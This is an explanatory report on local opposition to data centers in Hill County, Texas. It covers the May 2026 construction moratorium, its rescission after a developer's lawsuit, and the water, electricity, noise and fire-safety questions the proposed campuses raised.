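# Local opposition to data centers in Hill County, Texas, and the May 2026 moratorium

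## Hill County, the proposed data centers and the order of May 2026

On 12 May 2026 the governing body of Hill County, a rural county in north-central Texas, voted three to two for a moratorium of up to twelve months on the construction of new data centers outside the county's cities. It appears to have been the first such moratorium by any Texas county. Residents who had pressed for it raised concerns about water, fire, noise and the loss of the county's rural character. The county's attorney had warned before the vote that the county lacked the power to impose it. After the vote, a developer sued for $100 million in damages, and on 4 June, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, the same five officials voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium.

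### The county and its government

Hill County is roughly 55 miles south of Fort Worth, where Interstate 35 splits into one branch for Dallas and one for Fort Worth. The Hillsboro Economic Development Corporation, a public body that markets land to employers, advertises that either city is about an hour's drive away. Around 36,000 people lived in the county at the 2020 census. *Hill County*, a profile by HOTCOG, the regional association of local governments, puts the population of Hillsboro, the county seat, at nearly 8,500. The profile traces the county's economy to farming on fertile soil and describes a newer manufacturing trade in Hillsboro.

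A commissioners court governs each Texas county and, despite its name, is not a court of law. Voters in each of four precincts elect one commissioner, and the whole county elects a county judge, who presides over the court and votes in it. The court sets the budget and the tax rate and maintains the county roads, but it has much less power over private land. The Lakelander (2026), a local newspaper, reported that County Judge Shane Brassell reminded residents at a February 2026 hearing that the court had only a limited ability to dictate what happens on private property.

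The other four members in 2026 were Jim Holcomb (Precinct 1), Larry Crumpton (Precinct 2), Scotty Hawkins (Precinct 3) and Martin Lake (Precinct 4). Holcomb introduced the moratorium. The Lakelander reported that Holcomb and Crumpton voted for it and Hawkins and Lake voted against it, which left Brassell to break the tie. Hawkins also wanted to stop data centers, but by a method he thought was lawful.

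The order applied only to unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city's limits, where the county is the only general local government. Texas cities can use zoning to decide which uses to allow on which land, but most counties cannot. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026) quotes a signed letter to the company, the developer that later sued, in which Brassell confirmed that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The only permit the letter mentioned was for septic systems. Before 12 May, then, a company that bought farmland in unincorporated Hill County could start building a data center without asking the commissioners for permission.

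### What the developers proposed to build

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers have held websites, email and company records for decades, but artificial intelligence has made the new ones far larger. Training a big AI model keeps tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes still more chips. Developers therefore tend to describe a campus by the megawatts of power it can draw rather than by its floor space.

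Data centers employ few people once they are built. The City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro Provident Data Center Project*, an information page for residents, roughly estimates that a typical hyperscale data center (the kind that serves the largest technology companies) has $3 billion of real property and 50 to 80 permanent jobs, while a typical large factory has $490 million and 350 to 500 jobs. The city cautions that these are general figures and do not describe any project in Hillsboro.

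Most of Texas gets its electricity over a grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT. Developers must pass ERCOT's studies before connecting a very large site. The amount of power they are asking for is hard to estimate, even for ERCOT. According to FOX 4's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026), ERCOT projected that data center demand could rise from around 10,000 megawatts in 2026 to around 235,000 within six years, and the state's utility regulator sent the forecast back as too high.

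Nobody had a full list of the projects in Hill County. In February, Brassell knew of one active project and one other proposal, near the town of Abbott, whose backers had not been in touch since a first meeting. By the day of the vote, the count was "at least eight". Brassell told The Texas Tribune that this number came by word of mouth, from hearing about farmers who had sold land to data center developers, and that developers did not have to disclose their plans to the county. The county learned of some projects after the proposed moratorium appeared on the court's agenda and companies that opposed it began to call. Lee (2026) reported in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* that there were as many as eight projects and that many could have their own power plants.

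Eight is a rough count, because some of those land sales may never lead to a data center and Brassell may not have heard of others. Four projects have a known name, size and approximate location.

| Project | Land | Place | Position under the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | About 2,000 acres | Just outside Hubbard | Exempt, because construction had begun | The Lakelander |
| Provident | About 300 acres | North Hillsboro | Almost certainly out of reach, as city land | City of Hillsboro |
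| Project Aquila (RCM Hill) | More than 800 acres | Unincorporated land near Hillsboro | Halted | RCM Hill |
| Abbott Land Holdings | 270 acres | Near Hill County Road 3106 | Sought a waiver | The Lakelander |

Nexus was the furthest along. Its developer, Nexus Data Centers, began preparing the site in November 2025 and described a campus of four buildings of 400,000 square feet each, with a power plant large enough to run them. Oladimeji (2026), in *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project*, reported that the project would be 600 megawatts and run on natural gas. The planned buildings have since grown. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the first at 491,378 square feet, with a cost of $400 million, a start in January 2026 and completion in October 2027.

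That start date put the first building safely inside the exemption for projects under way. It is less clear whether the exemption covered the second. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered that building on 25 June, with a start date of 30 June, so work on it had apparently not begun when the moratorium was in force. The court rescinded the order before anyone had to decide whether a new building on a site already under construction counted as an existing project.

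Project Aquila was the largest known project that the order stopped. Between April 2025 and January 2026, RCM Hill signed contracts with four landowners for the right to buy adjoining parcels, and it planned a 1,235-megawatt data center. By the common Texas rule of thumb that one megawatt supplies about 250 homes, that equals the peak demand of some 300,000 homes, in a county of 36,000 people. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026) placed the site near Hillsboro, and RCM Hill checked that it lay outside every city and every extraterritorial jurisdiction, the belt around a Texas city in which the city has limited powers. The company says it learned on 12 May, the day of the vote, that ERCOT had approved its two technical studies. Those approvals made Aquila eligible for Batch Zero, ERCOT's one-time joint study to decide which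 large new users get grid capacity first.

Much less is publicly known about the Abbott Land Holdings project. Judging by its name, it may be the proposal near Abbott that Brassell mentioned in February.

FOX 4 wrote that residents had already lived with problems from data centers operating in the county. This seems to be wrong, at least for large data centers. The only active project Brassell knew of in February was Nexus, which was still preparing its site.

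### Whether the order reached the Provident site

The most attention in the weeks before the vote went to a tract where Provident Data Centers, a Dallas developer, wanted to build. Provident's project was the only one the Texas Tribune named when it described residents' and officials' fears in its report on the moratorium. The Hillsboro Economic Development Corporation owns the tract and has had it under contract to Provident since September 2024. The contract runs through November 2026, with an option to extend. Provident's engineers have discussed as many as 12 buildings.

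Whether the moratorium could apply to the project depended on whether the tract was inside the Hillsboro city limits. The Tribune placed it "in north Hillsboro". Oladimeji (2026), in *Concerns Grow Over Proposed 300-acre Land Sale for Data Center Project*, also placed it there, beside the industrial park. Baxtel's trade directory entry, *Provident*, is the most explicit and places the tract inside the city limits, off US Highway 81.

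The zoning is better evidence than a trade directory, which is not an official record and could be wrong. The City of Hillsboro describes the land as zoned for heavy industrial development, and a Texas city can zone only land within its own limits. Jessica Trew, the director of the economic development corporation, also discussed the zoning rules in the summer of 2026, when the city was considering an amendment to them. She told KXXV, a Waco television station, that a data center could enter a heavy industrial area without a development agreement, because the existing ordinance did not require a specific use permit (a case-by-case permission from the city). Her statement would make little sense for land the city did not govern.

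So the Provident tract is very probably inside Hillsboro, and the moratorium would not have delayed it. Provident's broker also pursued neighboring private land, and if any of that lay outside the city limits, the order would have covered a campus that spread onto it. For the 300 acres that residents were arguing about, though, the decision was up to the city and the corporation that owned the land. Residents went to the county courthouse to stop Provident, but the county could only apply pressure, and the order they obtained fell hardest on RCM Hill.

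### The terms of the order

The order's formal title was the Hill County, Texas, Green Energy and Data Center Moratorium, and its scope was wider than most headlines suggested. In unincorporated areas it halted three kinds of new construction, along with related infrastructure:

- data centers of more than 1,000 square feet;
- power generation projects;
- large battery storage facilities, which are sites with banks of batteries that store electricity for the grid or for one big user.

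A thousand square feet is smaller than most American houses, so in practice the threshold exempted no commercial data center. The moratorium also covered power plants and batteries, which mattered because Nexus planned its own power plant and others might have done the same. Some of the anger at the May meeting was also about energy projects rather than computing. One resident told the commissioners that a solar development had already reached one property line and that a data center now threatened another.

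The halt was to last 12 months or until the commissioners adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards, whichever came first. In the meantime, officials were to study the effects on roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services. The order exempted existing projects, agricultural operations and anything inside city limits. RCM Hill describes it as a bar on starting construction, which suggests that developers could still have bought land, commissioned studies and applied for state permits during the halt.

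Section 4 of the order allowed the commissioners court to waive the moratorium for a particular project. According to RCM Hill, an applicant had to show compliance with state and federal law and propose measures to limit harm, but the section did not specify what to submit, how soon the court had to answer or by what standard it would decide. RCM Hill opposed the order and had reason to make the clause look vague. However, FOX 4 independently reported that the county could lift the moratorium in specific circumstances, and Abbott Land Holdings applied for a waiver.

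The waiver clause made matters worse for RCM Hill. ERCOT required a developer in Batch Zero to attest that it held every discretionary approval the local government required, meaning every permission an authority may grant or refuse on its own judgment. Before May, Hill County required none. RCM Hill argued that the waiver clause created such an approval, which the company did not have.

### From February to June 2026

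On 10 February the commissioners court approved a reinvestment zone for the Nexus site. A Texas county must take this step before it can consider a tax abatement, an agreement to forgo part of a new project's property tax for some years. On 7 April, The Lakelander reported, Brassell announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request for an abatement. A local group, Go Hillsboro, held a public forum on data centers on 16 April, with speakers from ERCOT and the governor's economic development office. On 24 April residents lined up at a public meeting in Hillsboro, many of them to oppose the Provident project. The court adopted the moratorium on 12 May after nearly four hours of public comment. The next day RCM Hill demanded that the county rescind it by 20 May. The county did not, and on 27 May RCM Hill sued the county, Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton in federal court in Waco. On 4 June Lake moved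 to rescind the moratorium, Hawkins seconded, and all five members voted yes. At the same meeting they adopted a checklist of plans and studies that developers must submit before they ask the county for a tax abatement, a road agreement or any other discretionary decision.

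## Water: what residents feared and what the projects would use

Residents raised concerns about water with the commissioners months before the moratorium. On 24 February 2026, while the court was negotiating a tax abatement with Nexus, Amy Teal told the commissioners she was worried about the project's water use during a drought. Jeff Mashburn, who said he had worked on data centers for a large engineering firm, asked how Nexus would meet its water needs. The Lakelander reported that Mashburn wanted an answer before the county considered an abatement. The commissioners discussed the abatement in closed session and took no action.

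By 12 May the worry about water had spread from one project to the whole county. Speakers at that day's meeting doubted that the water would last, The Lakelander reported, and the order listed groundwater among the subjects for study. Commissioner Holcomb said officials feared for local water supplies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Water Concerns Drive New Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But at the same meeting, Pervez Siddique of Prime Power, a developer of power plants for data centers, told the commissioners that one planned data center would use only as much water as five households, Lee reported.

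Residents and Siddique could both have been right, because a data center's water use depends mostly on how its operator cools it.

### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors. Evaporating water is usually the way to do this with the least electricity. Warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where part of it turns to vapor and carries heat away. Each gallon that evaporates removes a fixed amount of heat, so removing one megawatt takes about 9,400 gallons a day. Actual use is somewhat higher because evaporation leaves behind minerals that operators have to flush out with more water.

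Air cooling works more like a household air conditioner. Refrigeration machines and fans push the heat into the outside air. This uses little or no water but more electricity, especially on hot afternoons. Some designs that developers call air-cooled also evaporate water in the hottest weather.

In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates repeatedly through sealed pipes, carrying heat away from the servers. The operator fills the pipes once and tops them up. Google expects the first fill to take 1.5 to 2 million gallons per building, according to The Texas Tribune, which compared this to the average use of more than 6,000 households. That is their use for a single day, and the same water would supply fewer than 20 households for a year.

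Residents can't tell from the term "closed loop" how much water a project will use, though, because it describes only the pipes that collect the heat. The heat still has to leave the site, and the equipment that releases it may evaporate water. Accounts of the Stargate campus in Abilene, a west Texas site for OpenAI, differ widely. The Austin Chronicle reported a closed loop without evaporation and a first fill of around 1 million gallons. Slides from the University of Houston also describe a closed loop, but with water-cooled chillers that would use an estimated 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year to release the heat.

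Saving water at a data center can also increase water use elsewhere. The Tribune noted that some of the most water-efficient cooling systems use the most electricity, and many power plants need water too. Texas data centers used an estimated 34 billion gallons for cooling in 2025 and another 15 billion gallons indirectly, at power plants, according to the Houston slides. Much of that indirect use may occur far from the data centers, but several Hill County developers wanted to generate power on site. Gas turbines need little water by themselves, but a plant that also runs a steam turbine usually needs much more for cooling.

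### Hillsboro's talks with Provident

Provident's project is the only one in Hill County with a detailed public record of its water estimates. The City of Hillsboro's published timeline of the talks shows that City Manager Megan Henderson was warning about water before Provident appeared. In April 2024, developer Brian Glaser asked her about 1,000 acres for housing, and she replied that there was probably not enough water for a residential development of that size outside the city limits. Glaser later negotiated for Provident, and Henderson repeated the warning to the company's president in January 2025.

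In the summer of 2025 Provident's engineers gave the city a rough estimate that a finished campus of up to 12 buildings would need an average of 960,000 gallons a day with water cooling. Henderson answered, after consulting the city's engineers, that this was "an impossible amount of water for the city". Provident's engineers replied that designs varied enormously and that they would fit the actual numbers to what the city could provide. By 27 August the two sides had ruled out water cooling and raised the upper estimate for air cooling from 150 million to 175 million gallons a year.

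The table compares those estimates with household use and with the city's total use in 2017. It assumes that a household uses 300 gallons a day, as the Tribune's comparisons imply. The city total, 481 million gallons, comes from Hillsboro's 2018 water conservation plan, published on eCode360, a website for local laws.

| Estimate for the full campus | Gallons a year | Gallons a day | Equivalent households | Share of Hillsboro's 2017 use |
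|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cooling | 350 million | 960,000 | 3,200 | 73% |
| Air cooling, first estimate | 150 million | 411,000 | 1,370 | 31% |
| Air cooling, revised upper estimate | 175 million | 479,000 | 1,600 | 36% |

Hillsboro had 3,183 metered water connections in 2017, so the water-cooled campus would have used about as much water as a second town's households. Hillsboro residents used an average of 54 gallons per person per day at home. At that rate, even the air-cooled campus's 479,000 gallons a day would supply about 8,900 people, slightly more than the city's population.

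The water-cooled estimate may have been too low. Evaporating 960,000 gallons a day removes about 100 megawatts of heat, but Nexus planned 600 megawatts in four buildings. Either Provident assumed much smaller buildings or its engineers expected to evaporate water for only part of the year. In its general comparison, the city assumes that a typical data center uses 200 million gallons a year and a large factory uses 80 million.

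It is less clear why 960,000 gallons a day was impossible. The plant that treats Hillsboro's water can handle 9.3 million gallons a day, and the city used about 1.3 million in 2017. The 2018 plan describes the city's supplies as "ample" for present and future needs. But the plant also serves rural utilities and has to meet demand on the hottest days. The city's pipes and its right to buy water set further limits. Its four storage tanks together hold 1.2 million gallons, not much more than the campus would have used in a day. The 2018 plan also assumed that the population would grow by less than 1% a year, so it did not allow for a customer of this size.

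Drought would tighten these limits. In 2013, Hillsboro's daily water use per person ranged from 138 gallons in November to 235 in August, largely because people watered their lawns in summer. An evaporative cooling system also needs the most water in hot weather, so its demand would have peaked at the same time as the city's. Teal's concern about drought was reasonable, and an annual average does not address it because it hides the summer peak.

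Hillsboro might have gained water by fixing leaks. In the years before 2018, the city was losing about 35% of its water, or around 170 million gallons a year, nearly as much as the air-cooled campus would have used. But some of that loss was probably faulty metering rather than leakage, and the plan aimed to reduce the total only slightly by 2028.

To find out what the city could supply, Henderson asked Walker Partners, the city's engineering firm, to propose a study. Henderson sent the proposal to Provident's engineers on 11 November 2025, and they approved it seven months later, on 10 June 2026. The city approved it the following week. The study was to cover peak demand, sources other than the city's drinking water, and the new pipes and equipment that each phase would need. It could have shown whether Hillsboro could serve even the air-cooled version, but it had not begun when residents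 packed the courthouse on 12 May.

The question became less urgent for that site in August, when the city announced that Provident no longer had the land under contract (Belefanti, 2026, *Proposed Provident data center pulls out of Hillsboro deal*). It is unclear whether water was a factor.

### Who controls the water

Hillsboro's water comes from Lake Aquilla, southwest of the city. Texas owns the water in its lakes and rivers, and a large user needs either a state permit or a contract with a permit holder. The Brazos River Authority, a state agency that manages water in the Brazos basin, supplies the lake water under contract. The Aquilla Water Supply District treats it and sells it to Hillsboro and four water supply corporations, which are member-owned rural utilities.

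A developer outside the city could ask one of those corporations for water, but the corporation's board might refuse. In Hood County, another rural county southwest of Fort Worth, a local water utility turned down the developer of an 862-acre campus called Fort Spunky. The Hood County commissioners then revoked their approval of the campus plan, and the developer sued, arguing that a county could not reject a project over water. The utility's power to refuse water was separate from the county's power to reject the project.

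The alternative is to drill a well. Texas landowners own the groundwater under their land, but in much of the state a groundwater conservation district can require permits for large wells and limit pumping. The Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District covers Hill County. State law exempts small household and livestock wells from permits, but that exemption would not cover a data center. In Collin County, north of Dallas, a district board approved a data center's well in June 2026. The permit allows 150 gallons a minute, according to The Princeton Herald's *Data center near Princeton plans to use well water* (2026). Running the pump nonstop at that rate would produce 216,000 gallons a day.

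The main aquifer under Hill County is the Trinity. Decades of pumping by towns and cities have lowered its water levels by hundreds of feet in parts of the Interstate 35 corridor, although the decline has slowed as cities have switched to lake water. The Texas Water Development Board's *Hill County Water Supply Planning Information & Resources* (2024) shows that some communities have much less room for a large new user than others:

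- **Hillsboro** has no projected shortage through 2070.
- **Whitney**, which relies on the Trinity alone, could fall short by 8% of its demand in 2030 and 14% in 2070.
- **The county's smallest water systems**, which the planners count as a group, could fall short by 27% in 2030 and 35% in 2070.

These projections assume a repeat of the worst drought on record, before any new supplies or conservation. No public water system in Hill County reported being down to about 180 days' supply or less between January 2016 and November 2023, so the county was not running out of water when the board compiled them. The board also listed a demand of 4,120 acre-feet a year (about 3.7 million gallons a day) for steam-electric power plants in the county, with no source to meet it. That demand was in the plan before the data centers were proposed, and the shortfall would be a problem for anyone who wanted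 to build a steam plant.

Residents who worried about long-term supply had identified a gap in the planning. The projections come from a 2021 regional plan and do not reflect the recent proposals. KWBU's *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water* (2026) reported in August that the state's plan did not include projections for data centers either. Margaret Cook, who studies water at the nonprofit Houston Advanced Research Center, told the Chronicle that towns accepting data centers were using up water that planners had set aside for future residents.

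The commissioners court could do little about any of this. It does not allocate lake water, issue well permits or decide whom a water supply corporation serves. Under the checklist the court adopted in June, the county asks for information about a project only when the developer wants something from the county. A spokesman for Governor Greg Abbott told The Texas Tribune that data centers "are required to bring their own water", but Provident's talks with Hillsboro were at first about the city's drinking water.

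A city can have more influence over water than over land use outside its limits. In November 2026, KXXV's *New data center project being explored near Hillsboro* reported that another company was looking at a property outside the city limits. Hillsboro could not zone that land, but the company would probably need the city's agreement to use city water.

### How the industry's figures compare

Like Siddique, the Dallas developer Skybox Datacenters compared its water use to that of five households. It told a Texas House hearing in April 2026 that its average data center used less water than five typical households because of its closed-loop system, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water*. Five households use about 1,500 gallons a day, which is plausible for a building with a sealed loop and dry cooling, where the remaining water goes mostly to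 restrooms and occasional top-ups.

Developers have disclosed much higher figures for particular projects nearby. Fort Spunky would need up to 20,000 gallons a day, or 13 times as much as five households. For Comanche Circle, a 2,100-acre project also in Hood County, the minutes of a local water district meeting record a request for 150,000 gallons a day. The developer, Ryan Hughes, later told the Tribune that this number was wrong and that Comanche Circle and two other campuses would together use less than 50,000. Provident's upper estimate for air cooling comes to about 40,000 gallons a day per building.

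A data center's first fill can also use a lot of water. The request for Comanche Circle included 95 million gallons to flush and fill its system over seven years of construction, an average of about 37,000 gallons a day.

Industry representatives also compare data centers to golf courses. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *‘It will forever change who we are’* that people see a large number of gallons without knowing how much their local golf course uses. His point about scale is fair, since a course that puts two feet of water a year on 100 acres uses about 65 million gallons, roughly nine times Fort Spunky's maximum. But Provident's air-cooled campus would have used as much as two or three such courses, and the water-cooled version as much as five. Many golf courses can also use untreated or recycled water, which competes less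 directly with a town's drinking supply.

Hughes made a weaker version of the argument, saying that two nearby golf courses used more water per acre than the three campuses combined. A data center site can include a lot of land that needs no water, which lowers its use per acre but not the total that an aquifer or treatment plant has to supply.

Data centers still use a small share of Texas's water. The Houston Advanced Research Center estimated that they would use 25 billion gallons in 2025, or 0.4% of the state's water, and up to 2.7% by 2030, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Houston slides put the 2025 total higher, at 49 billion gallons including power plants, but give the same upper figure for 2030. A University of Texas white paper projected 3% to 9% by 2040. The top of that range would make data centers a major user, with a larger share than manufacturing has today (about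 7%).

These percentages don't measure the effect on a single town. Provident's water-cooled campus would have used less than 0.01% of the state's water, but almost three-quarters as much as Hillsboro used in 2017. Residents' fears were best supported when they were about a large campus drawing on a small water system. The evidence does not support the broader claim that every data center uses enormous amounts of water, and no disclosed plan shows that a Hill County project would dry up neighboring wells.

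### The missing figures

There is no known public estimate of how much water Nexus, Project Aquila or Abbott Land Holdings would use. RCM Hill listed a water study among the work it had commissioned for Aquila, so the company may know much more than its neighbors do. Siddique's figure was for a single planned data center, and the county had perhaps eight proposals.

*Data Centers in Texas* (2026), a review by the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance, an environmental group that wants more regulation, found no state or federal law that required data centers to disclose their water use. The state's utility regulator sent operators a survey, due in late May, but fewer than a third of the companies responded, and there was no fine for ignoring it. Hood County got more information because a special state law on protecting its watershed gave it a basis for reviewing development plans. Five of the seven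 plans submitted there included water projections.

Aquila's water use would depend heavily on how the campus was cooled, and nothing RCM Hill is known to have made public shows which method it was planning. Removing all the heat from a 1,235-megawatt campus by evaporation would take about 11.6 million gallons a day at full load, more than the capacity of the plant that serves Hillsboro and the four rural corporations. A sealed loop with dry cooling might need only a few thousand gallons a day.

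## Electricity, battery fires, noise and health

Dry cooling would have spared Hill County's water but used more electricity. Residents were already worried about how much power the Provident project would consume (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and the moratorium's supporters wanted time to study electrical demand (KERA News).

*An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026) describes opponents across the state who fear higher bills, a less reliable grid and pollution from gas plants built on site. Speakers at public meetings often treated these as a single electricity problem, but they have different causes, and a county could do something only about the pollution.

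### How much electricity

ERCOT (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 250 homes per megawatt at peak hours, which makes Project Aquila's 1,235 megawatts equal to some 300,000 homes. Press comparisons differ because some reporters use a home's average demand over the year instead. A Texas home averages roughly 1.6 kilowatts, compared with the 4 kilowatts at peak implied by ERCOT's figure, so Aquila would equal some 770,000 homes by the average. The peak figure is the better guide to strain on the grid on an August afternoon, while the average is better for judging a campus's annual electricity use, since data centers run day and night.

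There is no published total for Hill County's current electricity demand, but ERCOT's ratio allows a rough estimate for its homes. The county's 36,000 people make up about 14,000 households, which would draw around 56 megawatts at peak. Aquila would have used more than 20 times that amount.

| | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County's homes at peak | About 56 | Estimate from ERCOT's ratio |
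| Nexus | 600 | Oladimeji |
| Project Aquila | 1,235 | RCM Hill |
| Record peak demand on the ERCOT grid (August 2023) | 85,508 | ERCOT |
| Capacity ERCOT expected for summer 2026 | 104,850 | ERCOT |
| Requests from large users, May 2026 | 438,595 | Foxhall and colleagues |

The requests in the last row total five times the record peak demand on the ERCOT grid, and data centers account for 90% of them. ERCOT received 519 requests in two years, after 24 in the year before. It does not expect developers to build all the projects, and some are probably duplicates, because a developer can apply at several sites and build at one. In August 2026 ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that projects totaling about 100,000 megawatts would qualify for its first joint study. That is still more than the record peak, which had stood for almost three years by June 2026.

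Aquila accounted for less than 0.3% of the requests, so if Hill County had stopped it permanently, the statewide pressure on bills and the grid would hardly have changed.

### Higher bills

New demand can raise bills by raising the price of electricity itself. When demand grows faster than supply, grid operators have to use more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price for everyone who buys on that market.

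Large users also need new high-voltage lines, and Texas spreads the cost across the whole ERCOT grid. According to Magic Valley Electric Cooperative, a South Texas utility, ERCOT records the 15-minute peak in demand for each month from June through September. A utility's share of demand during those four peaks, which total one hour, sets its share of transmission costs for the following year.

This favors customers who can guess when the peaks will come. A data center that switches to its own generators on peak afternoons can avoid much of the charge, even though it uses the lines all year. Households running air conditioners on those afternoons mostly can't avoid it. Foxhall and colleagues reported that residential customers already pay more of these costs than industrial customers do. In August, regulators were still working out how much data centers should pay.

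Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to contribute to the cost of their grid connection, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These rules should screen out some speculative projects before anyone builds power lines for them. The law also requires the Public Utility Commission, the state regulator, to review the four-peak method by the end of 2026.

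RCM Hill expected to pay for at least part of its connection. In December 2025 it signed a cost agreement with Hilco Electric Cooperative, the local utility, and put down $100,000. A month later Brazos Electric, Hilco's wholesale supplier, approved a preliminary construction budget for the direct connection. But the cost of upgrades deeper in the network is shared, so Hill County residents would help pay for them whether a campus was built in Hubbard or in Abilene.

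A large customer can also lower bills if it pays its full share, because the fixed cost of the network is then spread over more electricity. Residents had good reason to worry about higher bills while regulators were still writing the rules, but nobody seems to have calculated how much any Hill County project would add.

### The reliability of the grid

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as people use at every moment. When they can't, ERCOT cuts off customers to prevent a wider collapse, as it did to millions of people in freezing weather in February 2021.

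Cutting off customers is the last resort. Some factories and other users agree in advance to reduce their demand in an emergency (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* estimates that declaring an emergency gives it access to about 2,500 megawatts of extra capacity, half of which Aquila alone would use at full load.

ERCOT expected its summer 2026 capacity to exceed record peak demand by about 19,000 megawatts. That is enough for 15 campuses the size of Aquila, but only if every plant performs as expected and the grid keeps nothing in reserve. In *An Assessment of ERCOTs Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* (2026), the consulting firm Brattle expects demand to grow faster over the next few years than companies can add conventional power plants.

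On the day of the moratorium, ERCOT approved two studies for Aquila. The steady-state study tests whether the lines and transformers can carry the load, and the stability study tests whether the grid would recover from a sudden fault. Neither study tests whether there will be enough electricity to buy. According to Foxhall and colleagues, ERCOT assumes that other companies will build power plants for the chance to sell electricity to data centers.

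Under Senate Bill 6, users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT is shedding load. ERCOT can also direct large data centers with backup power to use less grid power in an emergency. These rules would have applied to Aquila, and they should make a campus less of a threat to households than its size suggests, but they are untested in a shortage like the one in 2021. A campus that leaves the grid in an emergency will also probably start its diesel generators, exposing its neighbors to the exhaust.

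### Power plants on site

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant. Nexus planned to run on natural gas. RCM Hill wanted grid power for Aquila, but it had also commissioned gas and power generation studies for the site.

A campus that never connects to the grid doesn't add to its neighbors' transmission charges or take power from them in an emergency, but its on-site power plant exposes them to exhaust and noise. Senate Bill 6 mostly covers grid users, so it does little to regulate such a plant. The developer still needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator.

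Nexus was still under construction and had no measured emissions, but its planned size allows a rough estimate. A 600-megawatt gas plant running at full output all year would emit about 2 to 3 million tons of carbon dioxide. Its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, would depend much more on the equipment, so the air permit would be a better guide to them than the plant's capacity. At typical rates, an efficient plant with catalytic filters would emit about 150 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while simpler turbines without the filters would emit 800 tons or more.

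The county does not issue that permit. On 12 May, Brassell urged people to attend the state agency's public meetings when it considered permits, The Lakelander reported. In Hood County, residents of the Mitchell Bend area had tried to form a city so they could regulate noise and pollution from several gas plants. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents mobilize to rein in data centers* reported that they lost the vote and that five of the six data centers then proposed for the county were in the same area.

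The moratorium covered power plants as well as data centers, so if it had been lawful, it could have addressed this concern more than any other about electricity.

### Batteries and volunteer firefighters

The order also halted large battery storage facilities, and some residents thought the county already had too many. The Lakelander reported that on 26 May a resident of Blum, a small town in the northwest of the county, told the commissioners there were 11 such facilities. The resident linked them to wind, solar and data center projects. Data centers need their own batteries to keep the servers running until the backup generators start, and some campuses, including the one in Abilene, also use batteries as part of their regular power supply.

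The resident warned of thermal runaway, in which a lithium-ion cell overheats, for example because of damage or a defect, and starts chemical reactions that produce more heat. Chris Lamb of the Bryan Fire Department, southeast of Hill County, told KXXV that one hot cell can then set off the next. The cells also give off flammable and toxic gases, and they can reignite hours or days after the flames go out. Water cools the outside of a battery but may not reach the burning cells, so firefighters often let the unit burn and protect whatever is around it.

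Battery fires are a real hazard, but they are uncommon at storage sites, and the failure rate has fallen steeply since 2018. Newer sites usually keep the batteries in separate outdoor containers so that a fire in one is less likely to spread. The January 2025 fire at Moss Landing, California, which forced more than a thousand people to leave their homes, was in an older type of installation with many batteries inside one building. Someone at the 26 May meeting also asked whether Hill County had an evacuation or fire plan for its battery sites. The Lakelander (2026) reported that the commissioners adopted a hazard mitigation plan on the same day as the moratorium, but it is unclear whether the plan covered battery sites.

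Volunteers provide most rural fire protection in the county. The department in Abbott, a town of about 470 people, has 20 volunteers. Its president, Addilee Strickland, told KXXV that an ordinary industrial fire takes 2,000 gallons of water a minute and that the department's tanker holds 3,000 gallons. At that rate, the tanker would be empty in 90 seconds. Strickland said the department would also need more than $1 million in all and at least two ladder trucks, which it would have to borrow from Hillsboro or the town of West. The developers of the two data centers proposed near Abbott had not told the department whether they would help pay.

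A developer could store two hours of firefighting water on site and install sprinklers and hydrants. At 2,000 gallons a minute, the water would come to 240,000 gallons, much less than the 1.5 to 2 million gallons Google expects to put in one building's cooling loop. But unincorporated Hill County had no fire code to require these measures. The Lakelander (2026) reported that in April Holcomb suggested adding fire protection terms to the county's tax abatement guidelines, which would bind only companies that wanted an abatement.

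### The fire-code dispute of 4 June

At the meeting where they rescinded the moratorium, the commissioners considered adopting national fire safety standards to require more of developers. Greg Brown, the president of Emergency Services District 1, objected. The district is a local taxing body that helps fund the county's fire departments.

Brown warned that the standards could include rules for fire departments as well as buildings, and that volunteers would be unable to meet some of them. Departments would have to buy expensive equipment, and insurance might cost two or three times as much. Training and fitness requirements could force departments with mostly older volunteers to close. According to The Lakelander, Brown predicted that about five departments would close within six months, which could have left some residents without a local fire department.

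Brown knew the departments well, but the five closures were a personal prediction, and much depended on which standards the county adopted. The National Fire Protection Association, the main American publisher of fire standards, has separate documents for buildings, for battery installations, and for the training and health of firefighters. A county could in principle adopt the first two without the third.

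The commissioners moved toward a similar solution. Brassell said that international model codes dealt more with development than with fire departments, and that neighboring Johnson and Ellis counties were already adapting them. Hill County would also amend the codes to fit local conditions. The court tabled the item to keep working on the text.

Other Texas counties had already done this. The Boerne Star (2025) reported that Kendall County, near San Antonio, amended its international fire code to address battery storage after two companies proposed large sites in an area with a volunteer fire department. Guadalupe County adopted the 2024 edition of the code for its unincorporated land in January 2026, according to its *Fire Code Rules*.

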